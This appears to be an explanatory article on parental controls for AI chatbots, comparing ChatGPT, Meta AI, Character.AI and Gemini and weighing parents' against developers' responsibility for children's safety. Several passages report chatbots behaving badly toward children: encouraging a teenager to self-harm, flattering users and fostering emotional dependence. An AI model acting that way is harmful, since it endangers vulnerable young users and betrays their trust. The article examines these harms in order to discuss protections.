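# Parental Monitoring and Developer Responsibility for Children's Safety on AI Chatbots

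## How parental controls for chatbots work and why they are disputed

Parental controls for AI chatbots are settings that let a parent limit what a child's account or device can do, for example by restricting the hours when a chatbot answers or stopping it from making images. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in September 2025, after a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old user, and Meta and Google have their own versions. The dispute is over who should have to prevent chatbots from harming children.

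Some people would put parents in charge because parents, unlike the company, know the child. Others think the developer should make the product safe before any parent gets involved. A third group worries most about young people losing privacy when adults or software watch what they type. A person can agree with much of each view, and much of the dispute is about which should take priority when they conflict.

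Most American children aged 9 to 17 have used a chatbot. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children in that age group in March 2026, found that 67% had done so, ranging from 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds to 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds. 40% of the children said they used ChatGPT most, and 24% named one of Google's products. In October the same nonprofit published a second survey, of 1,211 children. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that 65% had ever used AI in their free time. That wording leaves out schoolwork, which probably explains the slightly lower figure. The share rose from 36% of 9-year-olds to 73% of 13-year-olds. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, so a lot of this use breaks the companies' rules. Jungco's *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork,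 Pew Data Shows* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that nearly two-thirds of teenagers had used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily.

Most children who use AI use it for fun and homework. But 37% of them told Common Sense Media that they had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and 57% had asked about their health or body. Some of these conversations are with companion chatbots, which people design or use for an ongoing, human-like personal relationship.

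Among children who had used chatbots, 17% said that one had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of those children told a trusted adult. That fraction is a rough estimate based on about 140 children, but it suggests that parents who wait for a child to report a problem will usually not hear about it. In addition, 44% of the children said no parent had ever talked with them about using AI safely. Researchers call such talk active mediation and call rules and limits restrictive mediation. Both are forms of parental mediation, which is how parents manage their children's media use.

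### Four layers, and who has to act

Parents who want to set limits can start with the controls built into the operating system of a phone, tablet or computer, which stay off until a parent turns them on. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, lists the usual ones, including approval before a child downloads an app, shut-off times and age ratings. Some controls now apply directly to chatbots. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apple's Screen Time can block the ChatGPT extension on Apple devices and that Microsoft Family Safety can block Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. These controls limit whether and when a child can use a chatbot, but do not affect its answers. They also work only on the device where someone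 set them up, and children under 12 who use a smartphone most often use a parent's.

Controls inside the chatbot can be more fine-grained, because the company that runs the chatbot also builds the controls. Most of them depend on account linking, which connects a parent's account to a child's. The company has to offer the link, and typically the parent has to request it and the child has to agree. ChatGPT also works without an account, as Common Sense Media points out, so the parent's settings don't apply when a child uses it without signing in.

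Monitoring apps are third-party software that scans a child's device or accounts and reports to a parent. They are one means of parental monitoring, which is a parent's gathering of information about a child's activity, whether by software or simply by asking. Parents can monitor a child without controlling what the child does, for example by using an app that only forwards the child's messages. They can also control without monitoring, as when a rule blocks ChatGPT after ten at night. *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls* (Nelson, 2025), a marketing article on the vendor's own site, presents the monitoring app BrightCanary as a way to fill the gaps in ChatGPT's own controls.

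A parent who uses a monitoring app has to choose it, install it and read what it sends, and the phone's maker has to give the app access, which it often does not. According to the California State Assembly, Apple's privacy design prevents outside apps from monitoring a phone's cellular data, so a child can suspend the monitoring by switching off Wi-Fi. The Assembly's paper relies partly on another vendor's blog for this claim, but there is little doubt that a phone's privacy protections also block a parent's software.

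The remaining protection is the built-in safeguard, which the developer applies to minors without any action by a parent. Examples include limits on sexual content and referrals to a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. To apply these safeguards, the company first has to work out who is a minor. This requires age assurance, which covers any method of establishing a user's age, such as asking for a birthday, checking documents or estimating. In one such method, age prediction, a model infers from account data and behaviour whether a user is under 18. If the model misclassifies a 15-year-old as an adult, the safeguards for minors will not apply, and the parents may have no way of finding out.

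### ChatGPT's controls, step by step

When OpenAI launched its parental controls on September 29, 2025, it was still building its age prediction system. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) therefore recommends the controls as the most effective way, in the meantime, for parents to get their teens into the age-appropriate version of ChatGPT. The extra content protections applied only after a teen's account was linked to a parent's, so teenagers whose parents had never heard of the feature did not get them.

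The basic procedure has barely changed since. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes it as of late October 2026. Either the parent or the teen opens the settings menu, selects "Parental controls" and enters the other's phone number or email address. The other person then has to accept an invitation. A parent can link to several teens, but a teen can link to only one parent at a time, so in a family with two households, one household gets neither the settings nor the alerts.

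Once the teen has accepted, the parent can manage eleven settings. One reduces sensitive content, by which OpenAI means graphic material, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals. Others turn off voice conversations, image generation or ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, or stop ChatGPT from visiting websites by itself. The parent can also schedule quiet hours, when the teen cannot use ChatGPT, and study hours, when new conversations open in a mode that guides the teen through a problem. The teen can see these settings but cannot change them while the accounts are linked.

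The default settings matter more than the number of controls, since many people never change them. Linking the accounts turns on the sensitive-content filter and the alerts but otherwise restricts almost nothing. Voice and image generation stay on, memory stays on in most places, and quiet hours stay off until the parent sets them.

The default appears to have changed for at least one setting, which lets OpenAI use a teen's conversations to improve its models. In the version of OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* from about the start of August 2026, this setting was off unless a parent turned it on. By late October, the page listed it as on by default. OpenAI may have changed the default or corrected a mistake on the page. Either way, a parent who had read the earlier version would have had reason to check again.

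In the terms used above, ChatGPT gives parents control but hardly any monitoring. Parents who link their account to a teen's cannot see the teen's conversations, chat history, real-time activity or a list of topics discussed. OpenAI's support staff will not give them a transcript on request.

The exception is the parental alert, a message to a linked parent when the company's system detects signs of serious risk in a child's chats. Three things can trigger one in ChatGPT:

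- a serious self-harm concern;
- behaviour that may be a sign of disordered eating;
- the closure of the teen's account over conversations about acts of violence.

For self-harm, software first flags worrying prompts, and a small team of trained reviewers then decides whether the situation shows acute distress. If they think it does, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. Reviewers also check concerns about disordered eating in ordinary chats, but not in ChatGPT Work or Codex, OpenAI's tools for longer tasks and for programming. OpenAI added the violence trigger in July 2026. An update in the Swedish edition of the launch post, OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), describes the trigger as narrow and excludes fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger.

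The alert contains a brief description of the type of concern and some resources, but no part of the conversation. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes raise a false alarm and would rather do that than stay silent. It also warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss things. Parents may want much more. Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 parents a dozen simulated exchanges between a child and a chatbot, and most of the parents wanted a message right away whenever their child asked about a sensitive topic. A sample of 24 is too small to show what parents in general want. But "sensitive topic" is a far lower bar than "acute distress", and alerting parents at that lower bar would take away privacy that OpenAI has chosen to leave to teenagers.

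Either the parent or the teen can unlink their accounts at any time. If the teen does, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer change the settings or receive alerts. Restoring the link requires a new invitation, which the teen can ignore. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older.

The largest change since the launch came on August 18, 2026, when OpenAI announced a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Users enter it automatically if they state an age in that range or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. It includes protections around self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content, and it reminds users to take breaks. OpenAI's rules for this version also require the model to avoid romantic talk, not to foster a teen's emotional reliance on it, and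 never to suggest that it is conscious or has feelings. OpenAI added study hours and the alerts about eating disorders at the same time.

The default protections do not require a parent's involvement. Driscoll and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that a child who got past the parental controls received the same chatbot as everyone else. This is no longer true of ChatGPT, provided the system identifies the child's age correctly. Alerts and quiet hours, however, are still available only for teens with a linked parent. ChatGPT can give a teenager in acute distress a better answer than it did in 2025, but without a linked parent, no one at home is notified.

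### How other products compare

Meta's assistant, Meta AI, runs inside Instagram, Facebook and Messenger and also has its own app. Teenagers' accounts start in a content setting that Meta modelled on the criteria for films suitable from age 13, and a parent can move the teen to a stricter one. In April, Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) introduced a list of the topics a teen has raised over the past seven days, available to parents who turn on supervision, Meta's name for its linked controls. ChatGPT does not offer such a list. A parent can tap on "Health and Wellbeing", for example, to see whether the teen asked about mental health or fitness. The list includes topics on which Meta AI refused to answer, but not the conversations themselves.

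Meta added alerts in July. According to *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (Meta, 2026), a dedicated AI system flags chats that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm, and a person reviews each one before the alert goes out. Meta alerts the parent even when the teen's intent is ambiguous. It is also building a way to contact emergency services, without relying on a parent, when a user of any age seems to be at imminent risk. Meta brought the topic list to its separate Meta AI app on October 5, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). At the end of that month, it extended its alerts to cover teens who repeatedly search for self-harm content on Facebook, according to *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026).

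Meta went further with its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, and paused teenagers' access to them worldwide until a new version was ready. It had promised parents new controls over the characters in October 2025, and it announced the pause in a later update to that announcement, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). The pause also covered users who had claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction classified as teenagers.

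Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, made a similar choice. After lawsuits and the death of a 14-year-old user, it introduced age checks and then barred minors from open-ended chat. Google lets parents decide. They can turn its Gemini chatbot on or off through Family Link, a service for managing a child's Google account.

The table compares these products. The entries for ChatGPT and Meta AI come from the companies' own pages. Those for Character.AI, Gemini and monitoring apps come from the Assembly's paper and from Driscoll and colleagues, and are less detailed. A dash marks a detail not given in the source.

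| Product | On by default or opt-in | Transcript or topic summary | Alerts | Can the teen leave? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Teen protections on by default; parental controls opt-in | Neither | Self-harm, disordered eating, account closed over violence | Yes, at any time; the parent gets a notice | OpenAI |
| Meta AI | 13+ content setting on by default; supervision opt-in | Topics from the past seven days | Suicide or self-harm | — | Meta |
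| Character.AI | Bar on open-ended chat for minors, on by default | No open-ended chats to report | — | No link to leave; the bar depends on the age check | California State Assembly |
| Gemini with Family Link | Requires a parent's consent; the parent can turn it off | — | — | — | Driscoll and colleagues |
| Monitoring apps such as BrightCanary | Opt-in; the parent installs the app | Varies; some collect activity logs in one dashboard | Common in apps of this type | Switching off Wi-Fi on an iPhone can suspend some apps | California State Assembly |

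The last of the product columns matters because a control that a teenager can end with one tap works only as long as the teenager goes along with it. That may be sensible for a 17-year-old, but it is weak protection for a 13-year-old in trouble who does not want a parent to know. OpenAI's unlinking rule is the same for both.

### What "shifting the burden" means

Two terms come up often in arguments about who should protect children. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others, here child users, but it does not specify the steps. Safety by design is the principle that a company should make its product safe before release rather than leave safety to its users. For example, a toymaker follows safety by design if it makes every part too large for a small child to swallow. A competitor that sells small parts with a label telling parents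 to watch their child does not follow the principle. Whether it has met its duty of care depends on whether the label counts as a reasonable step.

Parental controls are better than a label because they do something once a parent has set them, but like a label, they require someone at home to act first. This is why critics say the controls shift the burden onto parents. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) described Meta's October expansion as placing parents "in charge of monitoring and restricting" what their teens do in the app, a role that involves work as well as authority.

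The claim has two parts, one about work and one about blame. The work is easy to underestimate. A family whose child uses ChatGPT, Instagram and Gemini must set up three separate systems, each with its own menus and its own rules about what information parents receive. An alert creates more work, which the parent has to do without knowing what the teen wrote. OpenAI advises the parent to check in with the teen, ask about their immediate safety, listen without judgment and help them reach a professional or a crisis line.

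Probably only a parent can do that last part, however, because a company cannot sit down with a child in person. In many cases, parents whose child used a risky chatbot already had that problem before they were given parental controls, and had fewer ways to deal with it. Offering controls therefore does not always shift work onto parents, but it does when the controls replace something the company could have done itself.

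A fairly simple check is to look at a child whose parents do nothing. In September 2025, such a child using ChatGPT went without the extra content protections, although OpenAI had already built them and could in principle have applied them to every user who gave an age under 18. The complaint seems to me to have been fair then. After August 2026, the same child gets the protections by default, and the complaint applies only to the features that still need a linked parent account, mainly the alerts. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for teenagers requires no work from parents, but it also applies to teenagers who came to no harm from such chat.

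Parental controls can shift blame from a company to parents even when the company does no less safety work itself. If a company applies every safeguard it can think of and also offers parental controls, but a parent never links the accounts and the child comes to harm, the unused controls did not cause the harm. They do, however, let the company point to a precaution the parent did not take. Blame is harder to assign when a child unlinks the accounts. A 15-year-old might do this late one evening while the parent is asleep, and by morning the notice is under forty other emails. The parent will get no more alerts. The company can show that it notified the parent, but the parent can answer that the company let the child unlink and chose how prominent to make the notice.

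## The case for putting parents in charge

People who want parents in charge mostly accept that parental controls make work for families. They think parents should do this work because raising a child is their job, and a legislature or a software company would do it worse. They disagree among themselves about how much the companies would still have to do.

In its strong form, the case is that tools and information for parents can replace legal mandates on how chatbots treat minors. Christopher Koopman and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technologies, argue this in *Trump's AI framework is a good start* (Washington Examiner, 2026). They oppose mandatory age verification, content restrictions and any duty on platforms to offer "safe" tools. They want something like a nutrition label for AI products and regularly published figures on how young people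 use them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a similar position, preferring public education and whatever controls companies choose to build.

The moderate claim is that parents need parental controls in addition to protections that work without parents' involvement. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to give parents control over privacy, screen time and content, and to require features that reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation. It warns against open-ended liability for companies.

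Meta also belongs with the moderates. In *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), it writes that parents "know their teens best and should have the final say", but the sentence before that is about the automatic restrictions on teenagers' accounts. Meta was responding to lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, so it had an obvious interest in stressing parents' role. OpenAI, which has a similar interest, also presents its parental controls as an addition to default protections.

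### What ITIF would have legislators do

The most detailed programme comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that solutions to violent and sexual content, long hours of use and one-sided emotional attachments "should start with parents". State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026, and she thinks many copy social media rules that have already failed.

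One of her main proposals is a "child flag". A parent setting up a phone or tablet could mark its user as a child, once per device. The operating system would pass that signal to apps and websites, and those with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child from seeing that content. Adults would not have to prove anything. But the flag is opt-in, so every app would treat a child whose parents never set it as an adult.

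Ambrose also wants legislation to give parents easy ways to control how long children chat, what content they see, and the rewards that some chatbots offer for continued chatting. Other proposals would require companies to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services, and to disclose paid content in a chatbot's answers. Mental-health chatbots would have to meet standards comparable to those for human professionals. Companion chatbots in roles like teacher or therapist would be subject to abuse-reporting rules similar to those for people in the same roles.

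She rejects age checks for all users, bans on chatbots for minors, content restrictions, government time limits, warning labels and a ban on targeted advertising. She also rejects rules against sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear. She considers a duty of care too vague because people disagree about what counts as harm. Companies afraid of lawsuits might then block helpful material about suicide or eating disorders along with dangerous material.

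ITIF's position falls between the two claims. Parents would decide most questions about content and time, and the law would require a few specific protections. When ITIF (2026) announced the report, Ambrose said Congress was "right to take children's chatbot safety seriously".

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and Microsoft among the donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. These donations don't make Ambrose wrong, but they are a reason to look more closely at one of her recommendations. She wants lawmakers to distinguish companion chatbots from general-purpose ones, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and to exempt the latter from rules against emotional dependence. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were seeking safety rules that exempt some of their key products. There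 is a good case for exempting a shop's customer-service bot, but the case for exempting ChatGPT is much weaker, because the 16-year-old whose death led to the lawsuit against OpenAI was using ChatGPT.

### Knowing the child

A company can estimate a user's age, but a parent may know that their 14-year-old is recovering from an eating disorder. The Cato Institute gives the example of a user who asks how many calories to eat. The answer might help someone who wants to start healthy habits but hurt someone in recovery. Ambrose adds that parents know how mature their child is, how closely an adult is supervising and what the child wants the chatbot for.

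Parents may notice that something is wrong with their child but not know about the chatbot conversations, which the company can see. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* describes the case of J.F., an autistic teenager in Texas whose mother sued Character.AI. His parents noticed that he had stopped talking and had lost twenty pounds. They searched his phone, found nothing and cut his screen time. They discovered only months later that he had been talking to chatbots which, according to the institute, encouraged him to injure himself.

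The institute, which former Trump administration officials founded, concludes that the law should give parents more information. It wants companies to link every minor's account to a parent's by default and let the parent choose, for example, between weekly summaries and immediate alerts. It uses Meta's phrase about the "final say" but thinks the voluntary approach has failed. Its plan differs from the moderate one because it would require companies to give parents the controls and disclose the risks but would not tell companies how to build the chatbot.

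A parent's knowledge is most useful before a child's first conversation with a chatbot. In *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on*, a Newsweek essay, Redeker (2026) gives an example from about two years earlier. Her children's tablets had every restriction switched on, and the children needed her approval to download anything. Her daughter, then about seven, saw an advertisement for an AI friend app while playing a marble-rolling game. The girl tapped "download", which sent a request to her mother's phone, and went to ask her in person. She said she could talk to the app about her day when her mother wasn't around. Redeker, who was at home all day, said no and explained that the "friend" was a computer without feelings.

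The device setting worked as intended. It did not require a linked chatbot account or a guess about the girl's age, and it stopped the app before she could exchange any messages with it. It also prompted a conversation that a silent block would not have. Approval before download probably suits younger children best, because their parents usually choose the device and a seven-year-old is less likely to look for a way around the approval step. A teenager can often open a chatbot in a web browser without downloading anything.

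J.F.'s parents had used a different setting, which blocked apps rated above 12+. The App Store rated Character.AI 12+, so he could install it at 15 without their knowledge. Such a filter depends on accurate ratings. An approval request at least shows parents the specific app, though they still have to recognise what it is.

Redeker found the controls insufficient. Approving the game gave her no say over its advertisements, and policing the tablets became so much work that she put them in a closet. She welcomes New York's new law on chatbot features for minors because parents "can only do so much". She has since founded an online platform for parents, The Digital Childhood, which gives her a stake in the subject. Her story illustrates how a control can work, but it covers only one family, so it is not evidence of how often controls work.

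### Different families, different settings

Parents also disagree about what chatbots should tell children. The Cato Institute asks whether a chatbot should check a user's age before it answers whether Santa Claus is real, and what it should tell a child who asks who Jesus is or why a friend has two daddies. No answer will suit every household. Children also differ, and Koopman and Frazier doubt that policymakers can judge how much freedom suits a child of 10, 13 or 16. Ambrose makes a similar point about features. A learning companion that celebrates a good test result may help a child, but one that acts hurt when the child misses a day may not.

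The same argument works against laws that favour parents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, opposes the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill that the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) presents as a way to empower parents while also requiring safe design. According to EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), the bill would make every covered provider offer the same "family account", including access to a full record of a teenager's conversations. Parents of teenagers could decline the account, but providers would have to build much the same monitoring system for an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old. EFF thinks parents should set rules for their own families and be free to choose a service with such accounts.

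Differences among families are a good reason to let parents adjust a setting, but they do not determine what the default should be. A safe default can still leave parents a good deal of choice. For instance, teenagers need a parent's permission to loosen Meta's 13+ content setting.

Families disagree about Santa Claus, but they hardly disagree about whether a chatbot should encourage a child to self-harm. The Cato Institute fears that a ban on such topics would also block children looking for help, and a crude ban might. Crisis referrals, which Ambrose supports, are a better answer because they direct the child to someone who can help.

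### Authority over upbringing

Even if a company could judge a child's needs perfectly, many people would say that neither it nor the government has the right to decide. Koopman and Frazier appeal to the Constitution, and American courts give parents considerable protection. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that required most children to attend public schools, partly because it interfered with parents' freedom to direct their children's upbringing.

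The Reason Foundation, another libertarian group, applies this thinking in *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* to a Senate bill that would bar everyone under 18 from companion chatbots. Parents who had tried a product and judged it suitable for their 17-year-old could not override the ban. Reason would still accept a law aimed at harmful conduct.

Parental authority has always had limits, though. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld a guardian's conviction under child labour law for letting a nine-year-old girl sell religious magazines in the street. Many rules for companies also would not override parents. A law that stops chatbots from encouraging children to hurt themselves takes away no choice that a reasonable parent would want to make. But a reasonable parent might want to let a child use a companion chatbot, and a ban on all of them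 would take away that choice.

Parents do not seem to see regulation as a rival, either. In the National Parents Union's *NPU Poll* (2026), eight in ten of 1,511 parents of public-school children said Congress must pass meaningful child protections. The organization campaigns for such laws, and few parents would reject protections described as "meaningful", so the poll is weak evidence of which laws parents want.

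It is also unclear how far companies accept the principle when it would reduce their own control. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools Meta announced in October 2025 would let parents switch off its AI characters but not its AI assistant. Parents could limit a teenager's time on the app to as little as 15 minutes a day. Meta later paused teenagers' access to the characters, even for those whose parents approved of them. Ambrose writes that Meta bars teenagers from the characters "unless a parent approves", but Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* makes no such exception. Both decisions may have been sensible, but Meta did not leave them to parents.

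NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, opposes even the CHATBOT Act. According to ArcaMax, the group argues that the bill conflicts with First Amendment rights. If parents get only the tools that companies choose to offer, the companies decide how much authority parents have.

### What age checks cost everyone else

A law that protects only minors gives companies a reason to find out who is a minor, and the strictest way to do that is to check everyone. Adults would then have to show an identity document, scan their face or hand over other records before using a chatbot. EFF contrasts this with a bouncer, who reads an ID card and gives it back. An online service may keep the information, and hackers may later steal it. The Cato Institute cites a breach at the messaging service Discord that exposed some 70,000 IDs collected to comply with British law. The GUARD Act would also require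 repeat checks, and EFF points out that companies would have to either store the sensitive data or collect it again.

This objection is hard to answer where a law requires documents, but other forms of age assurance are less intrusive. Most adults don't have to provide anything new for OpenAI's age prediction, although the company has to analyse their behaviour too, and an adult it mistakes for a teenager has to send a selfie. Ambrose quotes a "positive rate" of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, a company that estimates age from faces. That figure doesn't show how many adults the system mistakes for teenagers, and the burden falls on those adults.

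Some protections need no age check because they can apply to everyone. EFF wants privacy rules to work this way, and crisis referrals could too. Laws built on parental consent still require verification because, as EFF notes, a provider would need some way to confirm that an adult is the teenager's parent. The America First Policy Institute's linked accounts would likewise depend on app stores verifying users' ages. Ambrose's child flag requires much less data but protects only children whose parents turn it on. The White House suggests parental attestation, in which a parent vouches for the child's age, but this also works only if a parent takes part.

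### Useful tools and free speech

Broad restrictions can also deprive young people of useful help. Ambrose cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice, and points to the shortage of professionals in much of rural America. A chatbot is available at night, when a lonely teenager may have nobody else to talk to. OpenAI stresses homework help and quotes a Miami teacher who says not every student has someone at home who can help. EFF warned that an early draft of the GUARD Act could have kept minors away from everyday online tools, perhaps even search engines that use AI.

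These are good arguments against a general ban but weaker ones for making parents the main protection, because a student with nobody at home to help with algebra may also have nobody to manage the settings. The benefits are also uncertain, since OpenAI picked its own success stories and Ambrose accepts that researchers know little about how companion chatbots affect children.

The free-speech argument rests on the rights of minors as well as adults. EFF quotes the Supreme Court's view that minors are "entitled to a significant measure of First Amendment protection". When a government restricts speech because of its content, American courts generally ask whether a less restrictive measure would work. The Cato Institute notes that courts counted parental controls as such an alternative in earlier cases over children's online safety. Whether parents can use these controls therefore matters legally.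 *Rebuffing “Clever Kids, Clueless Parents” Mentality* (Calvert, 2026) urges courts to reject the idea that children are too clever and parents too inept for the existing tools to work. Calvert, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, would educate parents instead of restricting speech.

The America First Policy Institute replies that chatbots are not "modern public squares" because they answer individual users. In its view, this gives them much weaker First Amendment protection and leaves room for age verification and parental oversight. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, draws a more useful distinction between rules on how chatbots behave and rules on who may use them. Most objections about lost access and anonymity apply to the second kind.

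Rules on chatbot behaviour can still be hard to write. A New York bill would ban outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy", and someone would have to decide what counts as flattery rather than politeness. Ambrose would rather let parents choose through a setting. She defends sycophantic chatbots by citing research showing that users prefer them even when they give bad advice, but that finding is worrying for children who cannot yet tell good advice from bad.

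## The case for making companies responsible first

Most people who want companies to act first also want parental controls. Robbie Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, answered senators' written questions after a hearing on chatbots. In *Questions for the Record* (Torney, 2025), he calls robust controls "essential" and asks for some that ChatGPT still lacks, such as a dashboard of conversation topics. He also wants developers to redesign chatbots for young users and Congress to set binding rules, because "none alone are sufficient". He opposes asking parents to make up for a product that agrees with whatever a child says and keeps the child talking. He compares this to selling cigarettes with parental controls without changing the nicotine.

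The death of Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, led to the lawsuit against OpenAI. In *Questions for the Record*, Raine (2025) complains that ChatGPT had no parental controls when Adam began using it, and that OpenAI had failed to release a product that was safe without a parent's supervision. Parental controls address only the first complaint. Raine writes that shifting responsibility to parents for a dangerous product is "offensive, and it's ineffective".

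Child-safety groups made similar criticisms of the controls OpenAI announced in September 2025. Fairplay (2025), a nonprofit that opposes marketing to children, complained that the company was "still relying on parents to manage teens' experiences". CHILD USA, which works on child-protection law, credited OpenAI with a step towards safety by design. But it asked whether an opt-in feature that teenagers could easily get around would reduce harm or only create "the appearance of diligence". The 5Rights Foundation, a British charity, had already made this argument about social media. It campaigned for Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, under which online services should give children strong privacy settings by default.

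### What a company can do and a parent cannot

A developer decides how readily its chatbot agrees with people, whether it talks as if it had feelings and what it does when someone mentions suicide. A parent can turn off ChatGPT's memory but cannot train it to disagree with a teenager more often. Torney wants chatbots to ask young users probing questions and point them towards friends and family, changes only the developer can make.

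The developer also has the conversations. The Raines thought ChatGPT was a study tool. Raine (2025), in *Written Testimony*, says OpenAI's systems flagged their son Adam's messages for self-harm, but nobody called his parents. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, points out that Adam had a paid account, so OpenAI held payment details that might have helped it reach the family. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. She told senators that she had not been allowed to see his last messages and that the company claimed them as trade secrets (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025).

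Raine and Garcia were suing these companies, so their testimony gives one side of each case. But OpenAI clearly could have built a way to contact parents, because it launched such a feature two weeks after the hearing.

Many parents don't know there is anything to look for. Torney cited a 2024 survey in which seven in ten teenagers had used AI chatbots but only 37% of their parents knew. More parents probably know now.

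A change by the developer also reaches every child at once. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would automatically apply teen protections to users it judged to be under 18, which required nothing from their parents. By contrast, a Texas mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee that her family had screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media, but "he still got past it". She testified as Jane Doe, and her account matches the case of J.F. described above. The filter had allowed Character.AI because of its 12+ rating, and correcting that rating would have fixed the problem in every home that used the same filter.

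The companies also profit from children's use, which several senators and witnesses treated as the underlying cause of the problem. This is the least certain part of the argument. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, but one that sells monthly subscriptions earns nothing from an extra hour of chat and has to pay for the computing. It still wants customers to come back, and a chatbot that flatters them may help. But the argument doesn't depend on the profit motive, because a well-meaning company would have the same power over its product.

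### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi generalized this kind of reasoning in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He thought that accident law should try to keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions low. One way is to place the duty on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. This need not be the person who behaved badly. If sparks from a train set fire to a farmer's crop, and a spark guard costs less than leaving a strip of field empty, the railway should have the duty even if nobody was careless.

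To apply this to chatbots, suppose that a million households each have one child who uses a certain chatbot, and that 1,000 of these children come to serious harm every year. Suppose also that the developer could prevent half of these cases with a safeguard that costs $20 million a year, and that parents could also prevent half if every household spent an hour setting up controls and about ten minutes a week checking on the child's use. That is roughly ten hours a year, or $200 per household if an hour is worth $20.

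| Who acts | Cost per year | Cases prevented | Cost per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $20 million | 500 | $40,000 |
| Parents in all households | $200 million | 500 | $400,000 |
| Parents in one household in five | $40 million | 100 | $400,000 |
| Parents of 10,000 children they know to be at high risk | $2 million | 100 | $20,000 |

The developer can prevent a case for a tenth of what it costs parents in general. If few parents take part, their cost per case stays the same, but 400 children whom parents could have protected come to harm. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, write that parental controls "don't help most families" because people don't understand or adopt them. If they are right, the row for one household in five is more realistic than the one above it.

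The last row gives the opposite result. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 cases would occur among 10,000 children whose parents already know about a serious problem, such as an eating disorder. If those parents spend the same ten hours and prevent half of those cases, they prevent harm more cheaply than the developer does. So the cheapest cost avoider can differ from one precaution to the next, even for the same chatbot.

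One hour is not an excessive estimate for setting up controls. Parent Zone, a British organisation that works with families on digital safety, reviewed eight services, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Its report, *Are online safety tools giving us false hope?* (2025), found that switching on every safety tool took an average of 79 minutes per platform. Nearly three in ten of the tools had changed within a year, so parents would have had to check them again. The research predates Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 and did not cover chatbots, and most parents would not want every tool. But families use several services, and each takes time to set up. Torney told Education Week (2025) that schools have run popular workshops to teach parents how to set up controls. The table leaves out the cost of these workshops.

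The estimate also leaves out the help children might lose because of the developer's safeguard. If the safeguard blocked $180 worth of useful answers per child each year, the total cost would reach $200 million and the developer's advantage over parents would disappear. Counting only engineers' salaries therefore understates the cost of strict safeguards.

Even when the developer is the cheapest avoider, action by parents can still be worthwhile. In the example, 500 cases remain after the developer's safeguard. If parents everywhere then prevented half of those, the cost would be $800,000 per case prevented. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so this would still be worth doing for the gravest harms.

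Real figures might look different, and companies are better placed than parents to find them. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test, asking who is better placed to weigh the cost of an accident against the cost of avoiding it and to act on the answer. A developer can count failures across millions of conversations, while a parent sees one child. CHILD USA wants developers to measure how long they take to detect grooming and to alert someone. Others could use such figures to check whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

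### Individual and structural remedies

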